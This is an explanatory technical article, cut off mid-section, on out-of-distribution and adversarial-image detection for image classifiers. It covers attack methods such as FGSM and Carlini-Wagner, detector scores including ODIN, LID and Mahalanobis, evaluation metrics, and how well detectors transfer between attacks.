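# Out-of-distribution detection, adversarial detection, and how well detectors transfer between attacks

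## Adversarial images, out-of-distribution images and how detectors are tested

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. It normally cannot decline to answer, so a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles gives a photograph of a mountain one of those ten labels, often with high confidence. Two lines of research study inputs that such networks handle badly. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for images from a source or class that the training data did not contain. Adversarial detection looks for images that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network misclassify them. Both rely on a detector, a procedure that scores every input and flags it as abnormal when the score crosses a threshold.

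If detecting adversarial images and detecting out-of-distribution images are the same problem, a single detector could do both. Many adversarial detectors learn from examples of one attack, but an attacker can use a different one. The evidence on both points depends heavily on definitions and test set-ups, which vary between papers even when they use the same terms.

### Two kinds of abnormal input

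The best-known adversarial image is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a small calculated perturbation to the photograph, and the network then classified it as a gibbon. They changed each pixel value by an amount that matches the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image. Course slides from the University of Toronto give the network's rounded confidence as 58% in "panda" before the change and 99% in "gibbon" after it.

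Formally, let $x$ be a clean image, written as a list of pixel values, and $f$ the classifier. An adversarial image is

$$x' = x + \delta, \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the budget that limits its size. The subscript $p$ sets how size is measured. With $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel value, with $p = 2$ it is the straight-line distance between the two images, and with $p = 1$ it is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) give this form in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work on both kinds of input. Strictly, it has a gap, because it compares the new prediction with the old one and not with the true label. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, closed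 this gap by discarding every test image that the classifier had already got wrong.

OOD images are harder to define. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that runs some forty methods under common conditions, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) complained that even the seminal papers lacked a definition, and proposed one. Under their definition, a new distribution is OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region contains more than that share of it and practically none of the training distribution. Their example is a photograph of a car given to a classifier of animals. Read literally, the definition applies to a whole distribution, so it cannot determine whether a single photograph is OOD. In practice, researchers treat an image as OOD if its true class is not among those the classifier can assign.

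### Shifts in meaning and shifts in appearance

The label check captures only one of the two kinds of shift that Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, which changes both the distribution of classes $P(Y)$ and the distribution of images $P(X)$. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance differs, so only $P(X)$ changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a bicycle shown to a system that has never seen one, and covariate shift with familiar objects at night.

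Yang and colleagues file adversarial images under covariate shift, next to changes of style. This has an awkward consequence. By the usual convention, which *COOkeD* (2025) spells out, an OOD detector should treat covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because the classifier ought to cope with them. A blurry dog is still a dog. But then the altered panda is still a panda, and an OOD detector that lets it through has made no mistake, while an adversarial detector that lets it through has failed at its only task. A detector with both duties has to ignore blur, which anyone can see, and react to a perturbation that nobody can. (Whether adversarial images also leave the training distribution in a statistical sense is a separate matter, for theory and measurement.)

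Researchers also grade OOD images by how far they lie from the training data. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD images also look obviously different. The standard training set is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The near-OOD sets used with it are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects. CIFAR-100 comes from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10, so a detector can hardly use style to tell them apart. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses these groups. ImageNet has a thousand classes, which makes it unclear what counts as a "similar" class, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how well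 existing detectors did on them. This sorting is part of the reason near-OOD images are found to be harder on ImageNet.

### The fast gradient method

The attack that matters most for questions of transfer is also the simplest. Begin with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $w^\top x$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, hence 3,072 values, which one can scale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring sign. Now change every value by 0.03, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each change pushes the score the same way, and the total is

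$$0.03 \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072 \approx 0.92.$$

In a logistic classifier, which turns a score of 0 into a probability of 50%, that lifts the probability to about 72%.

Random changes of the same size move the score far less because their effects mostly cancel. Their expected effect is zero, and if every weight had size exactly 0.01, their typical effect would be about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than that of the adversarial change. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an adversarial change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size, $m$ is the average weight size and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The effect grows with the size of the image even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed, so an attacker can move the score further on a larger image.

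A neural network has no single list of weights on its pixels. It does have a gradient, which describes how the loss $J$ (the measure of error used in training) responds to a small change in each pixel value. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$. The attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

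This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Detector papers train on it largely because it takes little compute, needing one pass of the same computation that training uses. It was also effective against the undefended networks of 2014. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A step of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

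Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this success that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the weighted sum above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly and weakened it. It found that a clean image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The 0.92 is therefore exact for a linear score but at best a guide for a deep network.

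Papers use the names of fast gradient attacks inconsistently. "Fast gradient method" (FGM) covers any single step along the gradient, and FGSM is the version that keeps only the signs of the gradient's components. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes a version that divides the gradient by its length, so that pixels with a steeper gradient change more. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used software package, gives a formula with no sign function under the heading "Fast Gradient Sign Method".

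### Other attacks

Several attacks repeat the gradient step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small FGM steps. Ma and colleagues use two variants of it. BIM-a stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the image, while BIM-b runs for a fixed number of steps (50 in their tests) and probably continues well after the first misclassification. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

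Other attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so their images tend to lie just across its decision boundary. DeepFool treats the boundary as locally flat, steps towards the nearest part of it and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW, or "Opt" in some papers) solves an optimisation problem that balances the size of the perturbation against success in fooling the classifier. EAD is a variant of CW that favours changing few pixels. JSMA goes further, changing the two most effective pixels at a time.

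All of these attacks need the network's gradients, but query-only attacks need only its outputs. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original while keeping it misclassified. HopSkipJump works similarly but needs fewer queries, because it estimates a useful direction from the outputs. Square changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. AutoAttack runs an ensemble that includes APGD and Square, and counts an image as broken if any attack in the ensemble succeeds.

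*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) describes BIM and APGD as variants of FGM. For a detector trained on FGM, detecting BIM is therefore an easier test of transfer than detecting CW or HopSkipJump.

### Attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector

The attacks described so far target the classifier, but an attacker can also target the detector. Karunanayake and colleagues organize their survey around this distinction. The method is nearly the same, except that the attacker follows the gradient of the detector's score instead of the classifier's loss. The goal is to change whether the detector accepts an image. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a house number so that an OOD detector accepts it as one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or alter an ordinary photograph of a dog so that the detector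 rejects it.

Karunanayake and colleagues use "robust OOD detection" for methods that stay correct under such attacks, and "unified robustness" for methods that deal with attacks on the classifier and with unaltered OOD images. The two goals ask for different behaviour:

| Input | Target of the perturbation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | none | accept |
| Adversarial image | classifier | flag, or classify correctly anyway |
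| OOD image | none | flag |
| OOD image altered to look normal | OOD detector | flag |
| Clean image altered to look abnormal | OOD detector | accept |

The definitions conflict in the last row. A robust OOD detector should pass the altered dog on to the classifier, since it is still a dog. Karkar and colleagues want their detector to catch any attempted interference, even when it fails to fool the network. A result on robust OOD detection is therefore weak evidence about adversarial detection, even when the papers have similar titles.

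A detector-aware attack uses a single perturbation to fool the classifier and evade the detector. Karkar and colleagues assume in their main experiments that the attacker knows nothing about the detector, and they test detector-aware attacks separately.

### Seen and unseen attacks

Training an adversarial detector requires both clean and adversarial images that the classifier did not train on. Karkar and colleagues use 90% of the classifier's test set to train the detector and 10% to test it, and they make an adversarial version of every image. In the seen protocol, they use the same attack for training and testing. In the unseen protocol, they train the detector on FGM and test it on a different attack. The drop in performance from the seen to the unseen protocol measures how well the detector transfers between attacks.

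Ma and colleagues follow a similar plan with an 80/20 split, but they also include noisy copies of the clean images, with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbation, and train the detector to accept them. Without these copies, a detector might learn only to detect that the pixels have changed.

An attack described as "unseen" may still have influenced the detector. Ma and colleagues' detector uses an image's distances to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and they chose that number by the average score across all their attacks. Their FGM result is identical in the seen and unseen experiments, which suggests that they kept the same setting for both. If so, the other attacks influenced the detector a little, even though none of their images were used to train it in the unseen test. OOD research has had a worse form of this problem. Zhang and colleagues list several earlier papers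 that tuned their methods on OOD test images, including Lee, Lee and colleagues' *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which applied one method to both OOD and adversarial inputs. OpenOOD v1.5 keeps separate OOD classes for tuning.

Detection results also depend on the choice of test images. Karkar and colleagues include attacks that failed to fool the classifier, which they find harder to detect. They note that Lee and colleagues kept only successful attacks. Results from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

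### Measuring a detector

Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A value below 50% means that the detector tends to score clean images as more abnormal than abnormal ones. Zhang and colleagues used only the highest class probability of a CIFAR-10 classifier as the score, and got an AUROC of 88.0% on near-OOD images and 90.7% on far-OOD images. The same score on ImageNet gave 76.0% and 85.2%.

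Karkar and colleagues use accuracy, the share of images a detector classifies correctly at one threshold. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that flags no images scores 50%. One that catches every attack but wrongly flags 20% of clean images scores 90%, and so does one that catches 80% of attacks and flags no clean images. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the last two detectors, though the difference would matter to most operators.

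AUROC has a related weakness, because it averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones that flag a third of clean images. Reporting the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate avoids this. Lee and colleagues reported both measures for a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the OOD images. The highest-class-probability score had an AUROC of 89.88% but caught only 32.47% of the house numbers at a 5% false alarm rate. At higher AUROCs, small differences can correspond to large differences in detection rate. A basic version of their own method had an AUROC of 93.92% and caught 54.51%, while ODIN, an earlier method, had 96.65% and caught 86.55%.

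Readers who compare such figures need to know which group each paper calls "positive", because nearly identical names can refer to different quantities. Lee and colleagues, like Karunanayake and colleagues, count clean images as positive, so "FPR95" in the survey is the share of abnormal images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of clean ones. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, so their "FPR@95" is the share of clean images the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD ones.

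Even a detection rate at 5% false alarms can flatter a detector, because test sets contain far more attacks than most real systems would meet. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is an attack and that the detector catches every one. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are attacks and all 100 raise an alarm. Of the 99,900 clean images, 5% raise an alarm as well, which makes 4,995. So

$$\frac{100}{100 + 4{,}995} \approx 2\%$$

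of the alarms are real. On a balanced test set the same detector would be right in about 95% of its alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does take the share of real alarms into account, but it reflects the mix of images in the test set, and a balanced set brings the flattery back. For half of the alarms to be real at one attack per 1,000 images, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Karkar and colleagues report false alarm rates below 5% for their detector on seen attacks and below 10% on unseen ones.

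## How detectors compute a score from an image

A detector's false alarm rate depends on the threshold applied to its score, and detectors differ mainly in how they compute that score. Some use only the classifier's final output. Others use its hidden layers, which turn the pixels step by step into lists of numbers (activations, or features) that the last layer uses to classify the image. A few work on the pixels directly. Detectors also differ in which parts of the computation need fitting beforehand, and on which images, which affects how well they transfer between attacks.

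### Scores from the classifier's output

The last layer of a classifier gives every class $i$ a number $f_i(x)$, its logit. The softmax function turns the $N$ logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(f_j(x)/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest OOD score, the largest softmax probability. A low score marks an image as abnormal.

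This score can work even though networks often give high probabilities to nonsense, because a detector needs only to rank inputs correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%, but real digits usually scored higher still, and the AUROC on the noise was 90%. Only the threshold has to be fitted. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the score as a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

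*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which changes the score in two ways. One was to raise the temperature $T$, to 1,000 in one of the main experiments. Suppose a ten-class classifier processes two images. For image A, one rival class has a logit 3 below the top one and the other eight are 10 below. For image B, all nine rivals are 6 below. At $T = 1$, the top probability is 95% for A and 98% for B, because A's closest rival takes nearly all of the remaining probability. At $T = 1000$, the order flips, with 10.08% for A and 10.05% for B, because the score now depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others. Image A could easily be a clean photograph of a dog that looks a little like a cat, and in that case the order at $T = 1000$ is the useful one.

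ODIN's other change is input pre-processing. Before scoring an image, the detector moves it a small step towards higher confidence in the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\right).$$

This is an FGSM step with the opposite aim. For small $\varepsilon$, the log of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient components, so images with larger gradients gain more. Liang and colleagues found that clean images tend to gain more than OOD images, which widens the gap between their scores.

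The temperature and the step size (often called the noise size, though the step is not random) both need tuning. Liang and colleagues chose among ten temperatures and 21 step sizes separately for each OOD test set, using 1,000 images held out from that set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives each OOD set its own step size, and it chooses the step size without any OOD images. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of OOD images for tuning seems unimportant, which may be true among OOD sets but does not extend to attacks. When Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN on FGSM images instead of OOD images, its detection rate for house numbers, on one CIFAR-10 network at 5% false alarms, fell from 86.6% to 40.3%.

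Softmax also throws something away. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the overall size of the logits never reaches the score. The energy keeps it:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(f_i(x)).$$

Clean images tend to have lower energy. Some papers, including *FodFoM* (2024), use $-E$ as the score so that higher means more normal. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a clean image with an image of a house number. Their top softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, barely distinguish them, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. Since $\log S_{\hat y} = f_{\hat y} + E$ at $T=1$, the top logits are about 11.2 and 7.1. Almost all of the difference in energy is a difference in the top logit, which softmax cancels.

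In this basic form, energy needs no fitting. *TriScore* (2026) adds a correction, estimated from clean data, for classes whose logits are high on all clean images. A different version, also called energy, fine-tunes the classifier so that energy is low on clean images and high on a stand-in set of OOD images. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proved that the ideal solution to this training problem is equivalent to a two-way classifier between the clean images and the stand-ins. The fine-tuned version therefore relies heavily on the stand-in images, which the basic version doesn't use.

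### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Two of the scores that later adversarial detectors use as a comparison come from a detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017. One of them, kernel density, measures how crowded the training data are around an image. Let $h(x)$ be the image's features at some hidden layer, and $X_c$ the training images of the class $c$ that the classifier predicts. Up to a constant,

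$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x_i \in X_c}\exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

and a low density counts as abnormal. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far away a training image can be and still contribute, and it matters a great deal. Ma and colleagues settled on 3.79 for handwritten digits and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. In the formula above, with $\sigma = 3.79$, a training image at distance 1 contributes 93% as much as one at distance 0. With $\sigma = 0.26$ it contributes less than a millionth. The stored features are clean, but Ma and colleagues picked the bandwidth by its average result across all their attacks, as they did with the number of neighbours for their own detector.

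The other score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at every step. To measure uncertainty, one leaves dropout on after training, runs the same image through the network many times and sees how much the predicted probabilities vary. With $p_t$ the list of class probabilities in run $t$ and $\bar p$ their average over $R$ runs, a natural measure is

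$$U(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R}\|p_t - \bar p\|^2.$$

Ma and colleagues ran the network 50 times with half the units off. If an image lies close to the decision boundary, some of the thinned-out networks will put it on the other side, so the variance across runs is high. An attack that pushes the image far past the boundary doesn't produce this high variance. In Feinman and colleagues' results, as Ma and colleagues cite them, only 4% of BIM-b images had a higher uncertainty than clean ones, against at least 74.7% for the other attacks. BIM-b images tend to have lower uncertainty than clean images, so a detector that has learned to flag high uncertainty will rank the two in the wrong order.

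### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density does not measure how a point's neighbours are arranged. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two points that each have 50 neighbours in the surrounding region, at the same average distance, and the same kernel density of 0.92. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.53 for the point whose neighbours lie roughly along a curve and about 4.36 for the other, whose neighbours are scattered in more directions.

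The idea behind it is that the number of points within a given distance grows faster in higher dimensions. If points fill a flat sheet evenly, doubling the radius takes in four times as many. In a solid it takes in eight times as many, and in $m$ dimensions $2^m$ times. Conversely, the growth rate gives the dimension. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance $r$ of the image. Then

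$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

and LID proper is the limit as $r$ shrinks to zero. If $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, the expression equals $m$ exactly.

Nobody knows $F$ for real images, so Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

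(Lee and colleagues print the reciprocal of this formula, which would turn the score upside down. They ran Ma and colleagues' code, so the slip probably did not affect their results.)

If four neighbours are at distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, as fractions of the farthest, the logarithms in the formula are 0.693, 0.357, 0.105 and 0. These add up to 1.155, so the estimate is $4/1.155 \approx 3.5$. With distances of 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the sum is 0.319 and the estimate is about 12.5. Nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The share of the volume within half the radius is a quarter in two dimensions and about 0.02% in twelve.

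The formula uses only ratios of distances, so the estimate stays the same if every distance doubles but can change a lot if the same amount is added to each. If the four distances in the first example were 10.5, 10.7, 10.9 and 11, the estimate would rise from 3.5 to about 48. A high LID can therefore mean that the data around an image spread in many directions, or just that the image is far from all of them. Ma and colleagues intend the first meaning, since they expect a perturbation to push an image off the lower-dimensional surface that clean images occupy, but the estimator does not distinguish between the two.

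To reduce computation, they look for neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean training images, with $k = 20$ for CIFAR-10. They compute one estimate per layer, counting operations such as pooling and dropout as layers, which gives 26 numbers for a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network. LID from a single layer began to separate CW attacks from clean images only in the later layers.

A logistic regression then combines the 26 numbers into one score. This is the same type of classifier as in the FGSM example, but it takes LID values instead of pixels and is trained on labelled clean, noisy and adversarial images. Lee and colleagues compute LID only at the end of each block of layers, so the version of LID in their comparisons has fewer inputs than the original.

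### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues replace nearest neighbours with a summary of each class. From the clean training images they compute the average feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and one covariance matrix for all classes together:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top.$$

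Here $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$, $y_i$ is the label of image $x_i$, and $N$ is now the total number of training images. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the usual spread in each direction:

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -(h(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.01. An image 0.5 away from the nearest mean along the low-variance axis has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$, while an image 2 away along the high-variance axis has $2^2/1 = 4$. Euclidean distance would rank the second image as far more abnormal. Mahalanobis distance ranks the first as more abnormal because clean images rarely fall that far from the mean along the low-variance axis. This makes it appealing for adversarial detection, where the change may be small but in an unusual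 direction.

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, fewer than the 512 features in the final layer of the network that Lee and colleagues used. A separate covariance matrix for each class would therefore have no inverse, which the formula needs. Sharing one matrix across all classes avoids this problem.

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share a covariance, the best classifier has exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained softmax network "might" be Gaussian too, which is their theoretical reason for using the Mahalanobis distance. This doesn't necessarily follow, because softmax can also be the right classifier for features with many other distributions. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean, by this distance, classifies about as accurately as softmax. That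 is decent evidence that the means and covariance describe the classes well, but weaker evidence that the distance is a good guide to abnormality far from all the classes, where few training images lie.

Lee and colleagues also pre-process the input as in ODIN, but with a step that raises $M(x)$ instead of the softmax score. They choose the step size from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. To combine information from several layers, they average the activations of each channel over the image, compute a separate $M_\ell(x)$ at the end of each block $\ell$, and take the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. They fit the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$ with a logistic regression.

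The means and covariances come from clean data, while the step size and layer weights are tuned by comparing clean data with abnormal examples (OOD images, FGSM images or images from the attack under test). The basic version, without either of the two tuned additions, caught 54.51% of house numbers. Either addition alone raised this above 91%, and both together raised it to 96.42%. Some of that gain might remain with equal layer weights and a fixed step size, which this comparison did not include.

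Other researchers who re-run the Mahalanobis detector have to make these choices again. Karkar and colleagues tried every step size from the original paper and reported the best result, which if anything favours the Mahalanobis detector over their own.

### The transport detector

Karkar and colleagues look at how an image's features move between layers. Their detector suits residual networks, in which each block computes a correction and adds it to its input:

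$$x_{m+1} = x_m + r_m(x_m).$$

One can picture an image as a particle that takes one step $r_m$ per block. Images of the same class take similar paths. An adversarial image starts next to clean images of one class and ends up among those of another, so somewhere along the way its steps have to differ from those of its original neighbours. For each block the detector records the average squared size of the step and its direction relative to a vector of ones:

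$$\left(\frac{1}{d_m}\|r_m(x_m)\|_2^2,\;\; \cos(r_m(x_m), \mathbf{1})\right),$$

where $d_m$ is the number of entries in the step. A step of (3, 4) and a step of (3, −4) have the same average squared size, 12.5, but cosines of 0.99 and −0.14. This is a very crude description of a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, since it reflects only how far the positive entries outweigh the negative ones. Karkar and colleagues report that the sizes alone already gave good accuracy and that one reference vector was enough. A network with 50 residual blocks yields 100 numbers per image.

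A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or adversarial. It learns to separate normal values from abnormal ones entirely from labelled clean and adversarial examples. Karkar and colleagues stress that the method, unlike LID and the Mahalanobis score, needs no statistics from the training data and has no hyper-parameter to tune, but this is true only of the features.

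They also train a separate forest for each predicted class, alongside a general one, and treat an image as detected if either the general forest or the one for its predicted class flags it. This can only raise the number of alarms, including false ones, but they apply the same rule to every detector they compare, so the comparison is even.

A simpler variant needs no attack examples. It adds up the squared step sizes over all blocks to get the image's transport cost, and flags any image whose cost falls outside the range that contains the middle 96% of clean images. About 4% of clean images will therefore raise a false alarm, whatever the attack. The variant works better on a network trained with an extra penalty on the transport cost of its training images. The penalty makes clean images move less and in more similar ways, so unusual movement is easier to detect. Karkar and colleagues claim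 high detection rates for this variant on only some attacks.

### Scores from pixels and from training images

The detector by Kherchouche and colleagues (2020) uses natural scene statistics and does not use the classifier being defended. In ordinary photographs, subtracting the local average brightness from each pixel and dividing by the local contrast gives values that follow a regular, roughly bell-shaped distribution. An adversarial perturbation slightly distorts that shape. The detector measures the shape and passes the measurements to a separate classifier trained to distinguish clean from adversarial images. It therefore responds to the changes an attack makes to the pixels, whether or not those changes affect the defended network.

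Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for instance by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing it, and compares the classifier's probabilities before and after. The probabilities should be similar for a clean photograph. Simplification may disrupt a carefully fitted perturbation, so the detector flags images whose probabilities change a lot. One can set the threshold using only clean images, but choosing the simplifications that work best on known attacks indirectly fits the detector to those attacks.

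Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, start from the training images that shaped a prediction. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image $z_{test}$ would change if one training image $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z, z_{test}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{test},\theta)^\top H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

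Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ are the network's parameters, and $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means the training image helps the prediction, and a positive value means it harms the prediction. For a clean image, the most helpful training images should also be its nearest neighbours in the network's final features, but for an adversarial image the two groups tend to differ.

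Cohen and colleagues' detector, NNIF, picks the $M$ most helpful and the $M$ most harmful training images. It records each one's distance from the test image and its rank among that image's nearest neighbours, then passes these numbers to a logistic regression. They choose $M$, between 10 and 500, using validation images that they have attacked. Most of these numbers may be unnecessary, since against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 the distances to the helpful images alone gave an AUROC of 99.79%, compared with 99.82% for all four sets. The amount of computation is a bigger problem, because each new image requires a pass over the training set. To get through their test sets, Cohen and colleagues searched only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images.

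They also adapted DkNN, an earlier nearest-neighbour method, for comparison. DkNN checks whether an image's neighbours have the label that the classifier predicts for the image.

### What each detector learns from abnormal examples

A detection network is the extreme case because it has no built-in definition of a normal input. Metzen and colleagues (2017) attached a second neural network to the hidden layers of the classifier and trained it to tell clean activations from adversarial ones. All of the second network's weights are learned from the contrast between clean images and the attack used in training.

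| Detector | Taken from clean images | Tuned or trained with abnormal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | nothing beyond the classifier | nothing |
| Energy | average logits, in one version | nothing, unless fine-tuned |
| ODIN | nothing beyond the classifier | temperature, step size |
| Kernel density | stored features | bandwidth, regression weights |
| Dropout uncertainty | nothing beyond the classifier | regression weight, including its sign |
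| LID | stored features | number of neighbours, layer weights |
| Mahalanobis | class means, shared covariance | step size, layer weights |
| Transport | nothing beyond the classifier | the random forest |
| Transport cost range | upper and lower limits | nothing |
| Natural scene statistics | nothing | the classifier of the measurements |
| Feature squeezing | threshold | in practice, the choice of simplifications |
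| NNIF | stored features, influence values | $M$, regression weights |
| Detection network | nothing beyond the classifier | every weight |

Attack examples are useful because they show which layers to focus on. Suppose a detector without them has 26 layer scores and flags an image when any score falls outside the range of 95% of clean images. If the scores were independent, it would flag $1 - 0.95^{26} \approx 74\%$ of clean images. To bring the total back to 5%, each layer could flag only about 0.2% of clean images, and the detector would miss weak signals.

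A detector that learns from one attack how to weight its layer scores can perform worse on another attack. For example, a detector might have two layer scores that vary independently among clean images, each with a standard deviation of 1. FGM shifts the first score by 6 and the second by 2, while CW shifts only the second, by 3. A regression trained on FGM will weight the layers in the ratio 6 to 2, which is ideal for FGM and gives an AUROC of practically 100%. On CW, the same weights give about 75%, because the heavily weighted first layer adds noise. Using the second layer alone would have given 98%, so the loss comes entirely from the weights, not the scores.

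The numbers are invented, but the attacks do differ in strength. On one CIFAR-10 network, Lee and colleagues measured an average largest pixel change of 0.25 for FGSM, 0.26 for BIM and 0.08 for CW, on the scale of the network's inputs. A detector trained on the coarse changes from FGSM may therefore miss the smaller ones from CW. The similar size of the FGSM and BIM changes is another reason to expect easier transfer to BIM.

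A detector is less likely to overfit to its training attack when more of it is estimated from clean data. A logistic regression on Mahalanobis scores can put the wrong weight on a layer, but the means and covariances that define distance within that layer still come from clean data. A detection network lacks this constraint and can learn any regularity in the training attack, including ones that no other attack shares. The Mahalanobis detector should therefore transfer better than a detection network. A score with nothing fitted to attacks should not depend on the training attack, though it may be weak against all attacks.

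The number of fitted parameters is a poor guide to how well a detector transfers between attacks. A detector that uses only dropout uncertainty fits one weight, yet the weight learned on FGM has the wrong sign for BIM-b. The transport detector learns its whole decision rule from attack examples, but Karkar and colleagues found that it held up better on unseen attacks than the Mahalanobis detector. Its forest receives only a size and a direction for each block, which leaves little detail specific to FGM for it to fit. A rule learned from one attack can work for others if they shift these features in the same way.

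## Theory and statistical tests on whether adversarial images are out of distribution

LID and the Mahalanobis score both measure where an image lies relative to clean data, so they can detect an adversarial image only if it lies away from that data, in pixel space or in the classifier's feature space. There is a good geometric reason to expect this of most attacks, but it also applies to some harmless images.

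### The manifold argument

Setting 3,072 pixel values at random will almost certainly produce static. Photographs take up a tiny part of the space of possible images, and many researchers assume that they lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. Turning a dog's head or dimming the light moves an image along this surface, while most other changes move it off the surface.

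Suppose the surface had 30 dimensions (nobody knows the true number). On average, a perturbation in a random direction would have only 30/3,072, or about 1%, of its squared length along the surface, so the image would end up almost as far from the surface as the perturbation is long. FGSM doesn't pick a random direction, but it changes nearly every pixel value, and nothing in the method keeps the image on the surface.

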